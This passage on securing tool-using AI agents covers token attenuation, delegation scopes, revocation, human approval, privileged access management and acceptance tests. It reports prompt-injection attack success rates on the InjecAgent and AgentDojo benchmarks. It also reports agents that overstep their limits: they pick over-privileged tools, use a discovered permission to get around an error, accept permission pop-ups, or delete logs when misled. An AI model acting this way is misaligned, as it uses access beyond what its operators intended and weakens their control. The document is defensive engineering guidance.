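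Speed is a weak reason to save decisions. Muruaga measured a full check at 0.05 milliseconds in the typical case and 0.24 at the 99th percentile, on an idle laptop and without network delays. A company that needs to save decisions because its policy server is far away can make them expire quickly. If they expire after 30 seconds, a withdrawn permission may keep working for up to that long, which may be acceptable for reading department totals but not for deleting records.

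The company must also decide what happens when the check can't get an answer. Muruaga's system refuses the call in that case, and also when it can't write to the log. This guarantees a record of every action, but if the log fails, every agent that depends on it will stop.

### Passing on less authority

When the billing agent hands part of its work to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions needed for that part, which is called attenuation. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder add conditions but not remove them. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a piece of text into a short code from which nobody can work out the key.

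Suppose the authorization server gives a token to the billing agent, which passes a narrower one to the query agent, which passes a still narrower one to a test agent. The server starts with a secret key K:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "task 302 for analyst-417")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "read usage, edit query, run query; until 18:00")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "monthly-billing only; edit or run; until 10:30")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "run only; until 10:15")
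```

Each code is the key for the next. An agent receives the text of all the conditions so far, but only the latest code.

| Agent | Code it holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Billing agent | s1 | Read usage records, edit and run queries until 18:00 |
| Query agent | s2 | Edit and run the monthly query until 10:30 |
| Test agent | s3 | Run the monthly query until 10:15 |

When the test agent makes a call, the query service uses K to recalculate the codes from the text. It accepts the call only if the last code matches and every condition holds. If the test agent deleted the "run only" line, it would need s2 to make the token valid, and it can't calculate s2 from s3. Adding a line that permits editing would not help either, because the earlier conditions would still apply.

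An agent can narrow a Macaroon by adding a condition, without contacting the authorization server, whereas OAuth token exchange needs a new request at each step. But nothing forces the billing agent to add a condition, so if it is careless or misled, it may pass on its own token unchanged. A basic Macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it.

Muruaga has the gateway narrow the scope instead of relying on the agent. A scope in this system contains permitted resources (R), actions (A) and classes of data (D), together with forbidden combinations of actions (X). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the limits for the second agent's role:

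```
new scope = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

An agent can't have any permission that the agent above it lacks, and it inherits all of that agent's prohibitions and may have more. For example, if the billing agent may not both read usage records and send outside email, no agent below it may do both.

A coordinating agent should not gain the permissions of the specialist agents it delegates to. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a coordinating agent that may ask a specialist to register an invoice. When the coordinating agent tries to call the registration tool itself, the system refuses, even though the tool exists and the request is well formed.

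### Shared budgets and session history

Narrow tokens do not stop several agents from jointly exceeding a limit. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they can buy two. To prevent this, the company needs one shared count. An agent reserves the item before buying it, and the system checks and updates the count in a single step so that two agents cannot both reserve the last item.

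The same problem arises when a purchase times out. The shop may have completed it without sending a reply, so the system should keep the reservation until it confirms the outcome. A retry should carry the same identifier as the first attempt so the shop can recognise the duplicate. But an agent may change its plan after the timeout and send a slightly different order, which the shop would treat as new.

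Muruaga's system keeps shared budgets for each session, including limits on the number of irreversible actions and the length of a delegation chain. What earlier agents have used counts against the budgets of later ones. The system also records the types of action taken in the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. The billing agent could send outside email only until it had read the usage records. Noyan recommended this kind of rule for task scopes.

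Rules about pairs of actions can miss longer sequences. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, write its contents to another document and send that document through an internal channel. Muruaga adds rules for such sequences. To test the whole system, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly, as though the attack on the model had already succeeded.

| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
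|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (InjecAgent benchmark) | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with one forbidden pair left out of the rules | 100% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The first two rows show how much depends on the list of forbidden pairs. Muruaga wrote that list knowing what kinds of attack the benchmark contained. A company writing its own rules may overlook a pair and won't have a benchmark to reveal the omission. The system also discards its history when a session ends, so an agent could read a file in one session and send it in the next.

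In separate AgentDojo runs with live models, the protection lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approval, and by 13.9 points when the system refused every call that needed approval.

### Withdrawing one delegation

Suppose the billing agent and a reporting agent both use the query agent, which in turn uses the test agent. If the company withdraws the billing agent's delegation, the query agent should stop working for it but continue working for the reporting agent. A system that treats delegations as a tree would shut off the query agent and everything below it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result as a difference between two sets:

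```
agents that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

G is the graph of delegations, and e is the delegation that the company withdraws. "Reach" is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by a chain of valid delegations, and "\" removes the second set from the first. Both sets include the query agent and the test agent, because a chain still connects them through the reporting agent, so neither loses authority.

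Each permission needs its own calculation. If the query agent received permission to edit only from the billing agent, it should lose that permission even though it can still run queries for the reporting agent.

The opposite mistake is to leave access in place. If the test agent belongs to another company, a system that searches only its own records may cut off the query agent but miss the test agent. A system can also miss agents when several delegations are withdrawn at once. Removing both the billing agent's and the reporting agent's delegations disconnects the query agent and the test agent, but removing only one disconnects no agents. A system that checks each removal separately would therefore miss both. In tests on random graphs, checking removals one at a time missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

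VERA's main test recorded delegations in 25 combinations of workflow and input. The workflows were built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents. In 320 cases, the affected agent had another valid source of authority. VERA kept the agent working in all of these cases, while the tree method shut it off every time. A method limited to one organisation's records missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organisational boundary. The workflows were controlled, so the figures don't show how often such cases occur in practice.

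VERA determines who should lose authority but does not notify the services involved. A service that hasn't been notified will keep accepting calls, so tokens still need short lifetimes. The method also assumes that one valid delegation is enough, which would be wrong for a payment that needs two approvals. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing access cannot recall information that has already reached someone or cancel a request a service is already carrying out.

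### When to ask a person

An agent may need a permission outside its scope or reach an operation that the company always wants a person to approve. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. It suggests requiring approval where mistakes would be serious, such as for system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a security agent, which might isolate a computer temporarily without asking but need an operator to confirm a lasting policy change.

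Information that the agent finds can help it use its authority but should not extend that authority. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a report to a named partner. The agent can look up the partner's address in a trusted directory. If a document contains an instruction to copy in a second person, the agent needs permission from someone entitled to give it.

An approval should cover one exact operation. If the analyst merely clicks "allow edits", the agent could show one change and make another. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a way to prevent this while keeping the credential away from the agent:

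1. The agent describes the exact operation, for example replacing version 12 of the monthly query with a particular text.
2. The user reviews the operation on a trusted device and signs a grant. The signature covers a fingerprint of the operation and a fresh value that prevents reuse. The grant also carries a key that unlocks the stored credential.
3. A separate program, the custodian, checks the grant, unlocks the credential and performs the operation.
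4. The agent receives only the result.

If the agent changes a word of the query after the user signs, the fingerprint no longer matches and the custodian refuses. Someone who steals the custodian's stored files cannot read the credential, because the key comes from the user. An attacker who can read the custodian's memory during an operation could still read it, so Yu and colleagues recommend special hardware for that part. The description also includes the version number, so an approval for version 12 can't overwrite a colleague's later edit.

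SUDP proves that the user approved the operation, but not that the user understood it. Approval also should not replace the agent's own permission. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* requires both the user's approval and the agent's permission, so approving a payment by mistake cannot give an agent a payment tool it should never have.

### Why fewer prompts can be safer

Users stop reading frequent prompts because allowing a request is almost always harmless, while refusing one delays the work immediately. Over time, clicking "allow" becomes a habit, and the rare harmful request looks like all the others.

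Suppose the March repair takes 200 calls. Of these, 194 read permitted records or make changes that the company can undo. The other six send information outside the company or make permanent changes, and one of those six is harmful.

| | Ask about all 200 calls | Ask about six calls |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each decision | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Total time | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes | 360 seconds, or 6 minutes |
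| Harmful requests among the prompts | 1 in 200 | 1 in 6 |

The analyst can spend six times as long on each serious decision and still finish sooner. The gateway still checks each of the other 194 calls against the scope. The numbers are invented, and the approach depends on sorting the calls correctly. If the company classified an outgoing message as reversible, the analyst would never see the request.

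On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval, so software can remove most approval requests. This result doesn't show how carefully people would review the rest. Shi and colleagues simulated one user who approved everything and another who reviewed everything carefully, and most people are probably somewhere in between.

Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping calls that carry out one decision, so that the analyst approves the correction once instead of approving every step of saving it. They also want the prompt to show what extra access the agent would gain and whether a less intrusive plan exists. If nobody answers, the system should refuse the call and let the agent continue with other work.

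### Harm within a permitted scope

One objection to relying on permissions is that they limit what an agent can reach, but not what it does there. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on company computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs, which its permissions allow.

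A narrower scope would have prevented this harm, since installing patches doesn't require deleting firewall logs. But the billing agent does need to edit the monthly query, and the permission that lets it correct the query also lets it break it. Muruaga's results show the same limit. Of the direct-harm attacks, 60.4% still succeeded because they needed only one action, which the scope allowed. On AgentDojo, 14 of the 18 attacks that got through used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event.

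The objection is therefore right that a scope can't guarantee good work. But a scope limits how much harm the agent can do, and other controls can reduce the harm that remains.

| Control | Harm it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Information-flow rules | Sending private data through a permitted channel | False or misleading content |
| Spending limits | Large or repeated payments | Losses up to the limit |
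| Reversible operations | Mistaken edits and deletions | Disclosures, and mistakes that nobody notices in time |

Information-flow rules keep applying to data after the agent has read it. The system labels the usage records as private, and anything the agent derives from them keeps the label. The agent could write to the accountant but could not include customers' names. The accountant needs the department totals, so someone has to write a rule that releases them. If that rule is too loose or a label is wrong, private data can still get out. Zhou and Zhang describe two such systems. Fides attaches labels for both secrecy and trustworthiness, and CaMeL separates planning from the processing of data and tracks where each value came from. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and reduces how many tasks it completes.

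Spending limits need to cover the total as well as each payment. An agent that may refund up to $50 at a time could pay out $50,000 in 1,000 refunds. A total limit of $500 a day would cap losses at that amount per day, but it would also delay some legitimate refunds on busy days.

The most useful protection for the query itself is probably a way to undo the change. The query service can keep every earlier version, and the company can run the corrected query on a copy before it replaces the live one. The agent must not be able to delete the old versions or the backups. Someone also has to notice the mistake, for example by comparing the new totals with the cloud provider's invoice.

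An agent can cause harm without taking a forbidden action. Shi and colleagues left two AgentDojo attacks out of their tests because the attacks only persuaded the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel. The billing agent could give the analyst a wrong but plausible reason for the March error, and the analyst might act on it. No check on tool calls will catch that, so a person or an independent test still has to check the agent's conclusions before anyone relies on them.

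## Managing agents as privileged accounts and testing the controls

Checking each call keeps the billing agent within its scope, but someone has to keep that scope correct for as long as the agent exists. The agent may run for years while analysts leave, developers add tools and the query moves to a new service. Companies already have this problem with the people who administer their systems. A database administrator can read or destroy almost anything, so a mistake or a stolen password does far more damage than it would on an ordinary account. Companies manage such accounts with a set of practices called privileged access management.

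### How companies manage human administrators

Suppose a database administrator has to restore a damaged table. In a well-run company, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The administrator asks for access, and says what it is for and how long it will take.
2. A second person who knows the system approves the request.
3. The administrator logs in with a password and a second factor, such as a fingerprint or a code on a phone.
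4. The access system switches the permission on for an hour. It may take the database password from a vault and open the connection itself, so that the administrator never sees the password.
5. The system records the session, as a video or a list of commands, and switches the permission off when the hour ends.

A manager also reviews who may ask for such access every few months, and the company removes a person's access on the day they leave. Vendors now sell the same method for software. Okta (2025) offers a vault for API keys and shared accounts, automatic rotation, access requests and "periodic certification", in which a reviewer confirms that an identity still needs its access.

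### Which controls carry over to an agent

Granting access for one task at a time suits agents better than people. An administrator who has to request access forty times a day will soon request a whole week at once, while software can make each request in a fraction of a second. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that standing privilege suits agents poorly because they do not know in advance which tool or file a task will require. An agent needs a credential before it can request anything, so its workload identity should only let it log in. The system grants permission to act separately, after examining the user, the policy and the requested call. Someone who steals the first credential can then request permission but has none to use.

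The second factor does not carry over to agents. Dwayne McDaniel, a practitioner quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that software has no fingerprint to scan and cannot do multifactor authentication as people do. A developer could give the agent a second secret, but whoever took over the agent's software would get both. A key locked in hardware is better because nobody can copy it. A second factor protects against someone else using the account, but it does not stop a misled agent, which uses its own valid credentials. For serious operations, a person has to provide the second factor by approving the exact operation on a separate device.

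Approval by a second person works if the company reserves it for a few operations, as Amazon did for production access after the Kiro disruption. Because people are slow, a company may want to use a second agent as the reviewer instead. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, against 599 outcomes that depend on authority. An extra agent may increase the number of agents that have to act together, or it may just be one more agent that can do the same thing alone. Gemini's model review has the first effect because it adds an AI reviewer to existing routes. Agents started by another agent can have the second effect. A reviewing agent therefore adds protection only if the first agent cannot act without it. If both run the same model and read the same hidden instruction, they may also make the same mistake, so a person should still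 approve large payments and the deletion of backups.

Agents' activity is easier to record than people's because every tool call is already structured data, but nobody can watch it live. The Five Eyes guidance warns that agents can outpace human monitoring. A fast agent can make 7,200 calls in an hour, and a supervisor who spent five seconds on each would need ten hours to read them. Software has to monitor the agent and pause it when something looks wrong, while people read the refused calls and a sample of the rest.

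Suspicious behaviour is harder to spot in an agent than in a person. An analyst who normally works office hours stands out by downloading 4,000 files at three in the morning, but the billing agent may have good reason to do the same if the fault lies in old records. Otsuka and colleagues find that agents have no stable baseline, because the same input can produce different actions and a configuration change alters them again. An alarm based on past behaviour will therefore either go off constantly or catch little. Fixed limits taken from the task, such as a maximum number of edits or a list of permitted recipients, work better.

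Periodic access review also works well for agents, but a fixed schedule is too slow because a developer can give an agent a new tool at any time, whereas a person's job may stay the same for a year. A change of model, tools or instructions should trigger an immediate review. The reviewer also needs to see all the agent's permissions together, because each system's administrator sees only some of them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends keeping a live view of each agent's total privileges across every system.

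Fast removal of an agent's access is the control companies most need to rehearse. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, Baron asked how organisations limit an agent's access when it misbehaves, and respondents could choose several answers. With each method, something may keep working afterwards.

| Method | Respondents | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent's identity | 49% | Tokens it already holds |
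| Revoke its session tokens | 49% | The identity, which can get new tokens |
| Shut down the environment it runs in | 42% | Stolen tokens and other copies of the agent |
| Block further activity with an automated workflow | 37% | Routes the workflow does not cover |
| Change access policies in real time | 33% | Services relying on a saved decision |
| Manual review and intervention only | 21% | Everything, until someone acts |
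| No clear mechanism | 7% | Everything |

At most 49% of the organisations use both of the first two methods, although a company needs both to stop an agent that is still running. Only 29% of respondents were very confident that they could revoke an agent's access quickly, and 35% were moderately confident. These figures reflect respondents' expectations, because the survey did not ask anyone to try revoking access.

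### The Five Eyes guidance

Six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, according to a notice from one of the six, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners identify privilege as a key concern and illustrate it with a fictional procurement agent.

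An organisation lets a procurement agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation grants it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Because these actions are logged under a trusted identity, they look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

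The agent in this story has its own identity, and the logs correctly name it. This did not help because nobody had reviewed its access since the first day, and payments did not need a second person's approval. A company that treated the agent like its finance administrators would have had both safeguards. It would probably still have missed the compromised tool, but the attacker could have done much less with it.

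On identity, the agencies recommend that organisations:

- give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates, through a managed identity service, decentralised identifiers or public key infrastructure;
- authenticate every call between agents, and from agents to services, with mutual TLS;
- keep a trusted registry that ties identities to authorised roles, and regularly compare it with the agents actually running;
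- deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry;
- limit each agent's role and permissions to the minimum its approved tasks need, and confine it to authorised actions.

On privileges, they recommend that organisations:

- restrict privileges to the minimum for the task and the narrowest scope possible;
- require just-in-time credentials, issued only when needed, for high-impact or privileged actions;
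- check who is calling against groups of users or agents, and demand a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call;
- require signatures on authorised commands, and check that nobody has altered the task's definition or its limits;
- make agents prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code;
- have a central policy service verify identity and authorization for each request;
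- score how far each agent can be trusted, and lower the score when it behaves abnormally.

The registry is the most useful of these, provided the company denies access to unlisted agents. Trust scores are the weakest because they depend on recognising abnormal behaviour, which is difficult with agents, and a misled agent that stays within its usual pattern would keep a good score. The agencies also expect mutual TLS to ensure non-repudiation, but it doesn't do this alone. It proves who was at the other end of a connection but doesn't sign each message, so a company that may have to prove who sent a payment order also needs the signed commands.

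The guidance also says that agents must not change their own privileges and that requests to delete logs should wait for a person's approval.

Its broadest advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this rules out the billing agent, which handles private usage records. Many organisations were already going further. In Baron's survey, taken four months earlier, 41% of respondents reported agents in infrastructure or IT operations, and 50% for security or monitoring. The agencies seem to expect this, since an organisation that followed the advice would have little use for their recommendations on high-impact actions. The advice is sensible for a company's first agents, but as a permanent rule it would probably be ignored, and the detailed controls are more likely to reduce harm.

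### The two OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published two lists in 2025 that are relevant to agents. One covers non-human identities, and its English headings appear in *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, an unofficial Japanese translation. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the other, which covers agents. The rows below follow the order of each list, and the entries in a row do not correspond.

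| | Non-human identities | Agentic applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improper offboarding | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Secret leakage | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Vulnerable third-party identities | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Insecure authentication | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Overprivileged identities | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Insecure cloud deployment configurations | Memory and context poisoning |
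| 7 | Long-lived secrets | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Environment isolation | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Reuse of identities | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Human use of non-human identities | Rogue agents |

The first list mostly covers badly managed credentials. Its top entry, improper offboarding, means leaving an identity active after its owner has left or its service has closed. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) reports that over half of organisations have no formal process for offboarding these identities. The tenth entry covers people working through accounts made for software, which is the reverse of an agent using a person's login. The log then attributes their actions to the software.

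The second list is about software that someone has misled or that goes wrong by itself. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes several forms of the list's third entry. A manager agent may pass all its access to a worker agent with a narrow job, an agent may keep credentials in memory that a later session misuses, and a weak agent may pass plausible instructions to a stronger one. The list also introduces "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, summarises as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege would limit what the billing agent can edit, and applying least agency would also mean deciding whether it should make the edit without the analyst.

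Both lists are better for finding omissions than for setting priorities. Skverer (2025), in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*, explains that contributors ranked the identity risks by how easy they are to exploit, how much damage they can do, how common they are and how hard they are to detect. The contributors came from security vendors such as Astrix Security, Palo Alto and Snyk, and relied partly on their own experience. Otsuka and colleagues note that the agentic list offers mitigations but no authorization controls that a company could implement directly. The procurement scenario needs both lists because it combines an overprivileged identity and a vulnerable third-party tool with abuse of the agent's privileges.

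### Should every automated actor count as privileged?

The case for treating every agent like an administrator rests on how many permissions go unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and another study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged. Excess permissions persist because the people and programs that hold them rarely use them. An employee may never discover that an old login can delete a database, and a program that follows fixed steps will never attempt the deletion. An agent looking for a way around an error may discover the permission and use it, as one did at PocketOS. It can also combine permissions that different administrators each thought harmless.

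Agents also tend to use more authority than they need, even when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) offered 11 models a choice of tools for the same request and confirmed that the less privileged tools could do the job. Across 544 scenarios, six of the models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. *FORTIS* (2026) reports the same tendency across model families under ordinary conditions. These results undermine the assumption that spare permissions will stay unused, but they come from benchmarks that presented the tools to the model, so they do not show how often a working agent goes looking for a forgotten credential.

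An agent can also gain new permissions. One that operates a phone sees the same permission pop-ups as the phone's owner, and *“Allow” to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) is about agents that accept them just to finish a task.

The main objection to managing agents as privileged accounts is the staff time it would take. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human identity. At that ratio, a company with 500 employees would have 72,000 non-human identities. Reviewing each one for ten minutes every quarter would take 48,000 hours a year (72,000 × 4 × 10 ÷ 60), or about 27 people working full time.

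Heavy controls also lead people to return to using personal logins and approving requests without reading them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says that malicious add-ons can exploit approval fatigue and overly broad permissions.

The objection is convincing for ordinary programs, most of which repeat steps that an engineer can read in the code. For AI agents, it applies only to expensive controls. Software can give every agent an identity, an owner, an end date and a log at little extra cost per agent. Second approvers and frequent drills take people's time, so a company should reserve them for agents that can do serious or lasting harm.

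### Tiers by reach and reversibility

Most cases can be decided by asking how much the agent can reach and whether the company can undo what it does. The four tiers below are the author's proposal, and each adds its controls to those of the tier above it in the table.

| Tier | Reach and reversibility | Example | Added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public or harmless data, and changes only to its own files | An agent that summarises product manuals | Own identity, named owner, end date, log |
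| 2 | Private data or one live system, with changes the company can undo | The billing agent | Access for one task at a time, saved versions, review twice a year |
| 3 | Several systems, or actions such as payments and outside messages | The procurement agent | A person's approval for serious operations, quarterly review and revocation drill |
| 4 | Other identities' access, or the backups and logs | An agent that manages cloud accounts | Two human approvers, access only in an agreed period, monthly drill |

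A company should choose an agent's tier from its effective authority, not from its job description. The agent that summarises manuals belongs in tier 4 if its token can also create users. When the two questions lead to different tiers, the higher one applies. The billing agent moves to tier 3 on the day it gains permission to send email outside the company, even if it has not sent any yet.

Tiers are too coarse for choosing between scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 service endpoints and one that reaches 11. Two agents in tier 2 may differ as much, so each still needs the smallest scope for its task.

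### An acceptance test

Before an agent goes live, and after any change to its model, tools or permissions, the company can run six tests. The tests and their pass marks are the author's proposals for a tier 2 or 3 agent, and no standard prescribes them.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Name the actor behind ten random log entries | All ten within 30 minutes, including the user or schedule behind each agent's action |
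| Attempt a forbidden call | Every route refuses it, and the owner gets an alert within five minutes |
| Count unused permissions | None without a written reason, and none that could cause permanent harm |
| Time a full revocation | No call succeeds more than ten minutes after the start |
| Have a sub-agent ask for more than its parent holds | The system refuses the excess and logs both agents |
| Remove an owner | A new owner accepts within seven days, or the agent's access stops |

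For the first test, someone who did not build the agent should pick entries from the log of the service the agent uses, including some that record people's actions. A failure is more informative than a pass because, if one entry in ten were untraceable, a sample of ten would contain no untraceable entries about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

The tester should send the forbidden call directly with the agent's credentials, because asking the agent to make it might only show that the model declines. The call should target something worthless, such as a dummy record created for the test. The tester should try it through the gateway, from the command line and straight to the service.

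Suppose the billing agent has been running for six months, and its grants now permit 40 separate operations. Logs from those months show that it used 12 of them:

- Unused operations: 40 − 12 = 28, or 70%
- Unused but needed for the year-end correction: 5
- Unused without a reason: 28 − 5 = 23

The agent fails, so the company removes the 23 operations, starting with the three that delete records. Of the 17 that remain, 5 (29%) are still unused, but each has a written reason. The repaired scope would have failed a rule that only required less than 10% unused, and meeting that rule would have broken the year-end correction.

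For the revocation test, the tester sets up a harmless read request through every route the agent can use, and repeats each one until the service refuses it. The clock starts at 10:00, when someone reports that the agent is misbehaving. The first drill might go like this:

| Route | Why it kept working | Last successful call |
|---|---|---|
| New logins | The engineer took four minutes to disable the identity | 10:04 |
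| The agent's own token | Issued at 10:03 for 15 minutes | 10:18 |
| A sub-agent's token | Issued at 10:02 for an hour | 11:02 |
| An old API key for the reporting application | Missing from the register, so the engineer found it late | 11:25 |

Full revocation took 85 minutes, as long as the slowest route. An engineer who stopped timing when the identity was disabled would have recorded four minutes. At two calls a second, a misbehaving agent could have made 85 × 60 × 2 = 10,200 calls before revocation was complete.

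The company then cuts both token lifetimes to five minutes and replaces the old key with the same kind of token. In a second drill, the engineer again needs four minutes, and a token issued at the last moment works for five more. The total is nine minutes, or at most 1,080 calls, and the agent passes. To get well below five minutes, the services would have to check each token with the login service on every call, which may be justified in tier 4. The drill should also count work already in a queue, because revocation does not cancel it.

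In the sub-agent test, the tester has the billing agent start a helper that requests payroll access, which neither should have. The tester should then check which permissions the helper received by default. If it has all of the billing agent's permissions, the system has copied the agent's authority instead of giving the helper only part of it, and should not pass just because it refused the payroll request.

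For the last test, the company disables a test account listed as the agent's owner, as it would if the owner had left. An automatic transfer of ownership to the owner's manager is not enough until the manager accepts it. If the agent stops working as soon as the account is disabled, it was probably running on its owner's credentials.

### Why an uneventful run proves little

An agent that has worked for months without trouble still needs these tests, because its record contains only what it did. Suppose one billing agent can read a single folder and another can delete the whole account. If both only read the folder, their logs will be identical. Zhou and Zhang argue that a normal benchmark run can leave excess access unused, so an evaluation also has to examine the unauthorized effects that remain possible.

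Checking every call does not catch permissions that an agent no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorization at each point from least privilege over an agent's whole life. Every call the billing agent made in March may have been properly authorized, but the agent kept its permission to edit the query through April and May, when it had no repair to do.

Many runs without an incident are not strong evidence of safety either. If an agent had a 1% chance of misusing a spare permission on each run, it would still have about a 13% chance of completing 200 independent runs without misusing it (0.99²⁰⁰). The calculation also assumes that the next run will resemble the last 200. If someone has just hidden an instruction in a usage record, the next run will be different, and the damage will depend on the permissions the agent holds that day, including those it has never used.
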